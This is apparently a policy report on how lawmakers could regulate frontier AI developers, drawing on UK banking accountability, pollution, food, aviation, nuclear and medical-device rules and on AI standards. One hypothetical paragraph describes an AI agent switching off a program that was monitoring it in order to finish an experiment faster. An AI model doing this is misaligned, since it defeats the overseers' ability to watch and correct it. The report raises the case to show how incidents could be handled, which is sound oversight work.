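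A bank must give the regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. The regulators must approve senior managers before they start. Each year, the bank itself certifies that certain less senior staff who could cause significant harm, such as investment advisers, are fit for their jobs. Most employees must also follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity.

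Senior managers also have a legal "duty of responsibility". A regulator can penalise a manager under this duty only if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden to the regulator in 2016.

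Published penalties against senior managers have been rare, and the two best-known early cases used the conduct rules instead of this duty. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without making sure the bank checked them properly. A safety executive at an AI developer could make the same mistake by accepting a product team's word that a model had passed its tests.

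The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) share responsibility for the regime. The government and both regulators now want to halve its burden while keeping individual accountability, according to the law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They consulted on changes in July 2025. The first new rules took effect in April 2026 and eased requirements on matters such as criminal record checks and temporary cover for senior posts, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

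The government also proposed to cut the deadline for approving senior managers from three months to two. This would make little difference at the PRA, which already decides 98 percent of applications within two months, according to the FCA (2026).

Larger cuts may follow. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulators proposed ending the certification requirement for about 139,000 people, and that the FCA estimated its proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year. For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the FCA of an appointment. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable people could be appointed.

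The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the cuts as a way to support economic growth. In *New rules?*, a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) warn that asking regulators to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. But annual certification of junior staff is expensive, and a law for AI developers could begin with the few most senior people.

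### Whether these duties change outcomes

Some of the best evidence concerns pollution. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made manufacturers track their toxic chemicals and plan how to use and release less of them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants subject to these laws with plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 plants over several years. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

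However, the states are difficult to compare. *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir's review of a book on such programmes, describes Bennear's warning that the states with planning laws had lower releases even before the laws took effect. Tracking the same plants over time helps correct for lasting differences between them, but releases in the 14 states might have been falling faster even without the laws. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state planning programmes, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

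The results from food are encouraging but harder to interpret. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in US meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the planning rules began. Illnesses from the seven main foodborne bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the government introduced limits on Salmonella at the same time, so the planning rules may not explain all of the decline.

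Robert Kagan's study of 14 pulp mills helps to separate the effects of management from those of fixed limits. According to Speir, Kagan found that mills whose managers were most committed to the environment produced a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. But the industry's largest improvements came when governments tightened pollution limits. A law can require managers to write a plan, but it cannot easily make them committed to the environment.

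Research on aviation is weaker. Matthew Thomas reviewed the studies for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012 and found few good ones, although companies that put effort into their safety management systems tended to perform better. Crashes are so rare that a study would need many years of data to detect a change, and US airlines were already very safe when the Federal Aviation Administration required them to have these systems in 2015.

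The PRA evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, partly by surveying firms. About 95 percent of the firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But these are the opinions of firms that the PRA supervises, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, so it cannot show whether misconduct or bank failures became less common.

### Duties for AI developers

A law for frontier developers could start by requiring each company to name an executive who answers for its safety framework. A written statement would list the decisions this person is responsible for, such as whether testing is sufficient and whether a model may be released or used internally. The aviation rule suggests choosing someone who can delay a product and pay for more testing, and at many developers only the chief executive can do both.

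Some developers already have part of this arrangement. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company follows its framework, and Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety decisions. But no frontier developer needs a regulator's approval to appoint its head of safety, whereas British regulators can veto the appointment of a bank's senior managers.

An AI developer's safety executive may also be under pressure to release products. US rules address a similar conflict at large banks by requiring a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, shortly before it failed. An AI law could require developers to report such a vacancy immediately and limit how long a stand-in may serve. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee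 that can hold back a release, and the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment have promised board-level oversight.

A risk officer also needs to hear bad news from staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels for raising safety concerns, and California requires large developers to have an anonymous one. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A stronger law would protect any employee who reports a serious danger, including engineers outside the safety team, and let them go directly to the regulator. It would also require the company to record what it did about each report. Such a record would have shown who received the staff warnings about security that reportedly went unheeded at OpenAI, and what those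 people decided.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules to cover insider threats, and control of model weights is an obvious place to start. A management-based rule would require a developer to know where every copy is, limit who has access to it and test whether an attacker could get in. The rule could let the company choose the technology but require that no employee be able to copy the weights alone. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including approval by a second person for access to weights. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger security as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

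Rules for developers' internal use of AI models could borrow aviation's duty to assess changes before making them. Before giving a new model access to the company's code or training systems, a developer would assess what could go wrong, restrict the model's permissions and decide who can shut it down. Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, while California requires only disclosure.

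The aviation loop could also handle individual incidents. Suppose a researcher reports that an AI agent, told to speed up an experiment, switched off a program that was monitoring it. The safety staff could search the logs for similar cases, remove the agent's permission to change monitoring programs, and count any further attempts. But they would struggle to rate the risk, because they could measure how often agents interfere with monitoring but not how likely this is to lead to a catastrophe.

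### When the duties produce only paperwork

Critics of these duties expect companies to write impressive plans and carry on as before. This has happened, sometimes with fatal results. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft, much like those nuclear operators submit. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. It concluded that the exercise had become a matter of paperwork because those involved assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

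The meat rules also had problems. The US Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, and Coglianese and Lazer report that 44 had significant violations. In 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors were at these plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices thought it might take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm's special knowledge may help it find dangers nobody else can see, but the firm can also leave those dangers out of its plan most easily.

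The meat plants still sold safer food on average, so incomplete paperwork does not prove that a rule has failed. The government could also test the meat for Salmonella, which gave it evidence that did not depend on the plants' records. Flight data provides similar evidence about an airline. The Nimrod safety case had no comparable check, and its reviewers did not challenge its gaps. For AI, the closest equivalents are logs of what agents did inside the company and independent attempts to steal model weights. A regulator that reads only the developer's risk assessment would lack this kind of evidence, like a meat inspector who sees only a plant's records.

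Personal penalties can help or make the problem worse. A manager who may have to show that they took reasonable steps has a reason to ask hard questions, but also a reason to collect reassuring memos. Abarca's case is useful here because the PRA examined whether the assurances were credible, not just whether they existed.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend that regulators get involved early when it is unclear what a good plan looks like and they have the capacity to review plans in advance. It is clearly uncertain what a good plan looks like for frontier AI, and the small number of developers makes advance review realistic. Officials could question a developer's plan for internal deployment before it takes effect, much as Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans in advance. US regulators had too few staff to do the same. They inspected most plants about once a year, and in about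 half of the visits the production line they had chosen to inspect was not running.

Flexible duties also work better alongside some fixed rules. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes how US pipeline operators must join notification systems that people call before they dig, and write their own programmes to prevent damage where risks are unusual. When regulators extended similar planning duties to hundreds of small gas utilities, many complained that they lacked the engineers to design a programme and asked for specific instructions instead. The largest AI developers have the engineers to do this, but a small company with a dangerous model might not. It could comply more easily with a short list of requirements, such as two-person access to model weights, than with an order to design its own safety system.

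## Linking a company's legal duties to technical standards

A legal duty to make "adequate arrangements" for safety is easier to follow and enforce once someone has written down what counts as adequate. Legislators rarely know enough to do this themselves, so many laws rely on technical standards. Laws commonly link to standards in four ways, two of which make the standard compulsory and two of which let a company comply by other means.

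### Writing a standard into law: medical devices

A regulation can give a published standard the force of law by naming it, without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this to replace the quality rules it wrote for medical device makers in 1996. Since 2 February 2026, these companies have had to follow ISO 13485, an international management-system standard for their industry. The rule covers makers of finished devices, which according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* include makers of accessories such as blood tubing.

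An international committee of experts from national standards bodies writes ISO 13485. The FDA cannot change the text, but it can add its own rules. In its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*, the FDA judges the standard "substantially similar" to the old rules as a whole and explains that it added requirements to clarify some concepts. *FDA QMSR* (2026), a guide from the testing and certification organisation NSF, describes the additions as a small set that avoids gaps and conflicts with other US law. If a clause of the standard contradicts a US statute, the statute prevails.

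If a hospital tells a company that makes infusion pumps that an alarm did not sound, ISO 13485 requires the company to investigate, find the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. The FDA's additions specify what the complaint record must contain, and separate US rules require a report to the agency if the fault could contribute to a death or serious injury. A company that skips the investigation breaks the law even if the alarm turns out to be fine. Its pumps then count as "adulterated", so the FDA can go to court to have them seized.

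The US rule refers only to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, so a new edition would not change US law until the FDA amended its rule. The current rule took four years from proposal to effect, and the standard was ten years old when it became compulsory. If a clause proves to be wrong, the FDA can decline to enforce it, but companies stay formally bound by it until the rule is amended. This delay does little harm to device makers because good practice in handling complaints changes slowly, but a 2016 standard for testing AI would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

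According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Say Good Bye to CGMPs and Hello to ISO 13485*, a copy of ISO 13485 normally costs about $250, but anyone who registers with the American National Standards Institute can read it online for free. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org could post standards free of charge once they had become part of the law.

The old rule kept a company's internal audits and management review minutes out of routine inspections so that managers would write them candidly. IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR ISO 13485 Inspection Playbook*, a software vendor's guide, lists both as open to inspectors under the new rule. Legislators writing a law for AI developers would have to decide whether inspectors can read internal safety reviews, which are more useful to a regulator if staff still write them frankly.

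### An engineering code with the regulator's corrections: nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also incorporates standards by reference, but it often attaches conditions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, which includes rules for building and inspecting the parts of a nuclear plant that hold water or steam under pressure. Volunteer engineers write the code in committees that include NRC staff, and ASME publishes a new edition every two years. The NRC reviews each edition and makes it compulsory, using conditions to tighten or exclude particular paragraphs.

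Between editions, ASME issues "code cases", which are mostly alternatives to a rule in the code. The NRC accepts some as they are and others with conditions. It lists the ones it rejects in a separate guide, according to NIST's (2024) summary of the NRC's July 2024 rule. An engineer can therefore look up any reviewed code case and see whether a plant may use it.

This review takes time. The 2021 edition of the code did not become law until 30 September 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) proposed adopting the 2023 edition in February 2026, by which time ASME had already published its 2025 edition.

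To reduce the delay, the NRC now publishes a final rule directly for uncontroversial code cases, and the rule takes effect unless someone submits a significant objection. It used this route in September 2025 for a batch of code cases due to take effect four months later (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). Cases that need conditions still go through a full round of public comment.

Existing plants adopt new editions of the code even more slowly, because an operator may use one edition for its inspections for a fixed period. The 2024 rule extended that period from ten years to two consecutive inspection intervals, usually about twenty years. An operator can also ask the NRC to approve an alternative to a requirement if it shows that the alternative is acceptably safe, or that compliance would cause hardship without a matching gain in safety. The public can read the incorporated parts for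 free on ASME's website, but printed volumes are expensive.

The regulator can step in when the code is inadequate, as it did after an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The operator was at fault, since it had left acid deposits on the lid for years. But the code required only a visual check for leaks, which inspectors could do without removing the lid's insulation. In February 2003 the NRC ordered the operators of all similar plants to inspect the metal directly. ASME then wrote a better inspection method as a code case, and in 2008 the NRC made it compulsory, with conditions of its own.

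The order closed the gap within a year, while a proper standard took six. An AI regulator would need the same power to go beyond a standard in an emergency. It could also publish a list of the methods for testing AI models that it accepts, accepts with conditions or rejects, as the NRC does for code cases. New methods appear every month, and the list would help developers choose between them.

### A presumption in the company's favour: EU product law

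The EU usually leaves standards voluntary but gives companies that follow them a legal advantage. The law sets out "essential requirements" in general terms, and the European Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies to write the details. For the AI Act, it asked two private organisations that work together, the European Committee for Standardisation and its electrotechnical counterpart (CEN-CENELEC). If the Commission approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the company does not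 comply.

The AI Act requires a company that provides hiring software, for example, to have a quality management system that covers design, testing, data and incident reports. If the company follows the harmonised standard for quality management, a regulator that doubts its procedures has to identify what is wrong with them. If the company designs its own system, it has to convince the regulator that the system meets the Act's requirements.

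The European Commission has only partial control over a standard's text. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it states that it may not interfere with the technical content, provided that the standard follows EU law and covers the essential requirements. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee but cannot vote. The Commission's main power is to refuse the finished standard. If a member state or the European Parliament objects after the Commission has cited a standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal ends the presumption, but companies still have to meet the essential requirements. A bad standard therefore does less damage in the EU than under US device law, where the standard is the requirement.

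Standards take about six years to develop on average. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules it issues itself if a standard is late or inadequate.

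There has long been a dispute over whether citizens may read harmonised standards for free. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these standards form part of EU law, in a case about crushed stone that had damaged an Irish youth centre. In 2024 it ruled in favour of Public.Resource.Org, the group from the American case, because an overriding public interest justified giving people access to the standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards it has cited, but refuses access to drafts and minutes on the grounds that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The German standards body DIN (2026) sold the draft of the first AI Act standard from €149.80.

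The EU system is also limited as a tool for entity-based oversight. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to review harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The AI Act's quality management standard is possible because the Act itself requires a quality management system. Without a similar legal provision, a standard on staff vetting or a safety team's authority would be hard to fit in.

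### An accepted method with room for others: European aviation

The EU's aviation rules also separate the legal duty from the method, but the regulator itself writes the method. A binding regulation requires every airline to have a management system that identifies hazards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which for larger airlines include a safety manager and a safety review board chaired by the airline's accountable manager. If an airline does all this, the authorities treat it as meeting that part of the regulation.

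An airline that wants to use a different arrangement must describe it in full to its national aviation authority and include an assessment showing that it still meets the binding rule. The airline may not use the arrangement until the authority approves it. The authority then informs EASA and the other member states, so they can spot a weak alternative. Under EU product law, a manufacturer can depart from a harmonised standard without such permission.

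EASA can amend these methods by its own decision after a public consultation, whereas a change to the binding rule has to go through the Commission and the member states. Consultation alone often lasts about three months, and a complicated change can take years. If a method proves unsafe, the authorities can demand immediate action while EASA rewrites it, because the binding duty does not depend on the method. All the texts are free on EASA's website.

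EASA also accepts some methods developed by other organisations. For example, its guidance on aircraft software accepts a standard from the industry body EUROCAE, which sets more demanding development and testing steps for software whose failure could cause a crash. Companies have to buy the standard from EUROCAE, although EASA's own guidance is free. EUROCAE published the current version in 2012, twenty years after the previous one, and EASA has used its own guidance to cover questions that came up between versions.

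The aviation model looks like the best of the four for frontier AI at present. A law could require developers to protect model weights against theft, and the regulator could publish one way to do so within months. A developer with a better method could apply to use it instead. The regulator would need staff who can judge whether a proposed method is actually better or only cheaper. Incorporation by reference is better suited to practices that have stopped changing, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights.

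### AI standards at the end of 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must give a reason for leaving any out. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the firms that issue certificates. It sets out what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs.

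The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit and a lost contract both count. The AI Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its own risks well under ISO/IEC 42001 while paying little attention to the job applicants its system rejects.

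CEN-CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). It covers how a provider of high-risk AI organises its development, documentation and monitoring, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. It is so far the only AI Act standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

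The Commission requested standards in ten areas in May 2023, to be delivered by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that one too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

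CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure, adopted in October 2025 to save time, that allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it did well in its public consultation. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next edition. EN 18286 seems to have had its vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed in June. Leaving comments for a later edition saves months, but companies may have to build systems around a text that the committee already expects to correct.

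The delay in standards also changed the law. In July 2026, the European Union's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as lifts apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The act's introduction lists late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The original dates had depended on the work of private committees that legislators could not direct.

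In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how organisations can govern, identify, measure and manage risks. A second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, from January 2025, is more specific and also covers the theft of models. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drafted practices for automated testing of language models, and a month later it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. The cyberattack benchmarks under the June 2026 executive order are classified, so they cannot serve as a public standard.

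The documents divide as follows. The list of European drafts draws partly on Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from the Luxembourg government.

| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Management-system standard | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard for auditing firms | Published 2025 |
| EN 18286, quality management | Management-system standard | Harmonised since October 2026 |
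| prEN 18228, risk management | Process that a provider applies to each system | Draft |
| prEN 18229, logging, transparency and human oversight | Product standard in three parts | Draft |
| prEN 18281, accuracy of computer vision | Product standard (test methods) | Draft |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity of AI systems | Product standard | Draft |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance for organisations | Published 2023 |
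| CAISI practices for automated tests | Voluntary guidance on testing models | Draft issued January 2026 |

The finished documents cover management, while most of the product standards are still drafts. This order makes sense because a committee can agree that someone must be responsible for testing long before it can agree on how to test. The risk management draft reached public consultation only in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

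The European standards were written for high-risk uses of AI, not for frontier models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

### What a duty could require before the standards exist

A regulator can give a duty some content before a standard exists. The Code of Practice requires companies to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, but no technical standard explains how a frontier developer should do so. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist based on the wording of the Code, related law and practice in other dangerous industries. It distinguishes four roles. In a typical company, a board committee would oversee the risk, the executive in charge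 of a model would own the risk, a central risk team would support and monitor that executive, and internal auditors would check all of them.

Five other subjects need similar treatment. Work on the security of model weights can build on research by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute. In 2024 they described 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. No one can yet be certified against these levels. The duties in the last column are suggestions, and each lets the developer choose the technical method.

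| Subject | What existing documents specify | What is missing | What the law could require meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan and document tests; CAISI's draft covers how to run and report automated ones | Agreed tests, pass marks, and rules on how hard testers must try to bring out an ability | Choose tests and stopping points before training, keep the full results and let an outside team repeat them |
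| Security of model weights | ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general; RAND's levels are specific to weights | A standard that defines the levels precisely and a way to verify them | Name the kind of attacker the company can stop, and pay outsiders to attempt a theft |
| Incident reporting | EN 18286 covers reporting procedures for high-risk AI | A common definition and form for frontier incidents, including near misses inside the company | Log every case in which a model gets around a control, and report the serious ones by a fixed deadline |
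| Internal deployment | ISO/IEC 42001 can cover AI that a company uses itself | Requirements for agents that write code or do research with little supervision | Keep a register of internal agents, their permissions and the person who can stop each one |
| Staff vetting | ISO/IEC 27001 includes background checks in proportion to the risk | Which posts at an AI developer need which checks, and how often to repeat them | List the posts that can copy weights or switch off safeguards, and check those people first |

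Staff vetting has the clearest model in another industry, nuclear power. US operators check a person's background and arrange a psychological assessment before letting them enter the protected parts of a plant alone, and supervisors then keep watching for changes in behaviour. An AI developer could adopt much of this for a few dozen posts. Applying it to the whole company would be intrusive and would conflict with privacy or employment law in some countries.

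Testing for dangerous capabilities is the hardest duty to link to a technical standard. A standards committee could specify how testers record their methods, how many attempts they make and which tools the model may use. It would struggle to set a pass mark, because nobody knows how a score on a test of biological knowledge relates to the chance of an attack. A regulator that needed a pass mark now would have to choose one on weak evidence and be ready to change it.

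### Who writes the standards

Critics argue that standards bodies let industry write its own rules and settle moral questions out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. The group wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents to be public.

The committee's makeup is hard to establish. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it has no official figures, the membership list gives no employers, and "independent" may include consultants with industry clients. The time members can give also matters more than their number, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years. The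 EU helps other groups take part, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, but that money has to cover standards of every kind.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration because the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before approving it (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Earlier that year, she had asked Commission officials whether they had any legal means of requiring them to be more open (Anjinho, 2026).

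The Commission's defence is that standards need people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users. This is a fair reason to include engineers, but they have no special authority to decide, for example, how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men. A standards body can often define how to measure that difference, while the legislature or an accountable regulator decides how large it may be. For frontier AI, the equivalent limit is how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and a committee in which the developers supply most of the expertise should not set it.

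The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into machinery law. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. If no law requires that record, a manufacturer can ignore a standard that describes it.

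### What a certificate proves

A second worry is that customers and officials will take a certificate as proof that an AI system is safe. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 shows only that an auditor found the required management processes in place. The company also chooses which of its activities an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, so it could include the department that sells a chatbot and leave out the one that trains new models.

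The usual example of how certification can fail is Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system under EU law and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. TÜV Rheinland never examined the business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them, and the founder later went to prison for fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test products, although it had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. By then the EU had decided to make unannounced visits compulsory.

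Defenders of certification can argue that the problem was how the EU used it. The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspections. An AI regulator could take the same approach, accepting a certificate as evidence that a company has working procedures but still checking the results itself. It could also require the certificate to cover the whole organisation, including research. ISO/IEC 42006 should improve auditors' knowledge of AI, but companies would still choose and pay their own auditors.

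## Combining approval of the company with tests of each product

Poly Implant Prothèse got through eight factory visits partly because nobody tested an implant. Testing one implant would not have been enough either, because the company could have filled the next batch with something else. Regulators of medicines and aircraft therefore approve both the company and the product. The same approach could work for frontier AI, but developers update their models so often that a regulator could not test every version itself.

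### Medicines

In the EU, a company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine, and whoever makes it needs a separate manufacturing authorisation. The marketing authorisation depends on evidence about the drug. Mark and Scher list the stages a drug goes through in the United States as discovery, preclinical research, clinical research, agency review and safety monitoring after it goes on sale. The manufacturing authorisation depends on good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as clean rooms, staff training, records and batch testing. Inspectors visit the factory to check that it follows these rules. The United States has no separate federal licence for drug factories, but the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the factory is inadequate.

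Thalidomide is a classic example of a danger that no factory inspection would have found, because the drug was harmful even when made perfectly. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it because there was too little evidence that it was safe. In the countries that allowed it, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies.

The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that made steroid injections in bulk, had the opposite problem. Its steroid was an old, well-understood medicine, but in 2012 mould got into the vials. More than 750 people fell ill and at least 64 died. The company operated under state pharmacy rules, so it had avoided the manufacturing rules for drug factories.

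Some faults get past both kinds of check. In 2012 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine. The new process produced traces of NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Nobody recognised the problem until 2018, because routine purity tests did not cover NDMA. This is one reason to keep monitoring products after approval. Davies and Smakman see a strong case for monitoring AI this way, because a system's behaviour can change with new data and good results in one setting may not carry over to another. They also found that some sectors monitor products poorly after approval.

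US rules sort changes to an approved medicine by how much harm they could do. A company must get FDA approval before selling a medicine with a major change. For a moderate change, it notifies the FDA and usually waits 30 days, during which the agency can object. It lists minor changes in an annual report. The company first decides which category applies, but the FDA can overrule it.

### Aircraft and airlines

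Aviation has more layers of approval. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, and a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and an airline needs an operator certificate before it can carry passengers.

A product with a sound design can still leave the factory in a dangerous state. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a two-month-old Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight, though nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 737 MAX aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

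Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so AI has no exact equivalent of a missing bolt. But a developer could test a model with one set of filters and tool permissions and then offer it to customers with another. Approval of the company would have to cover the steps between the tested model and the service people use.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

From 2017 to 2022 the FDA tested a system of appraising a software developer first and then asking for less evidence about each product. This is the closest precedent for AI because it concerned software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that detects irregular heart rhythms. Companies update such software often, but the legal framework for devices dates from 1976.

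*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, describes the planned steps. The FDA would appraise the company's "organizational excellence" and decide whether a product needed a review before sale. If it did, the review would be shortened. The FDA would then use data from real patients to check that the product remained safe and effective.

Nine companies took part in the pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Samsung. FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), says the number was small because a US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies.

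The FDA tested the idea in two ways. It re-examined applications it had already decided to see whether a company appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. It also prepared mock files for new products while the real applications went through the normal process. Reviewers needed either the full appraisal or a plain statement that the company was precertified, which they could accept without checking the basis for it. A summary of the appraisal raised more questions than it answered.

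The appraisals taught the FDA a good deal about the companies. It collected 250 measures of performance and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). The FDA learned more from tracking these measures over time than from reading a company's written procedures. But it had not set its criteria in advance, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It also struggled to make data from different companies comparable.

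The FDA concluded that a company appraisal could cover practices shared by several products, such as how the company controls changes to its code. An appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were especially valuable for riskier or novel devices. Even among low-risk devices, the FDA could not yet identify which would need only an appraisal.

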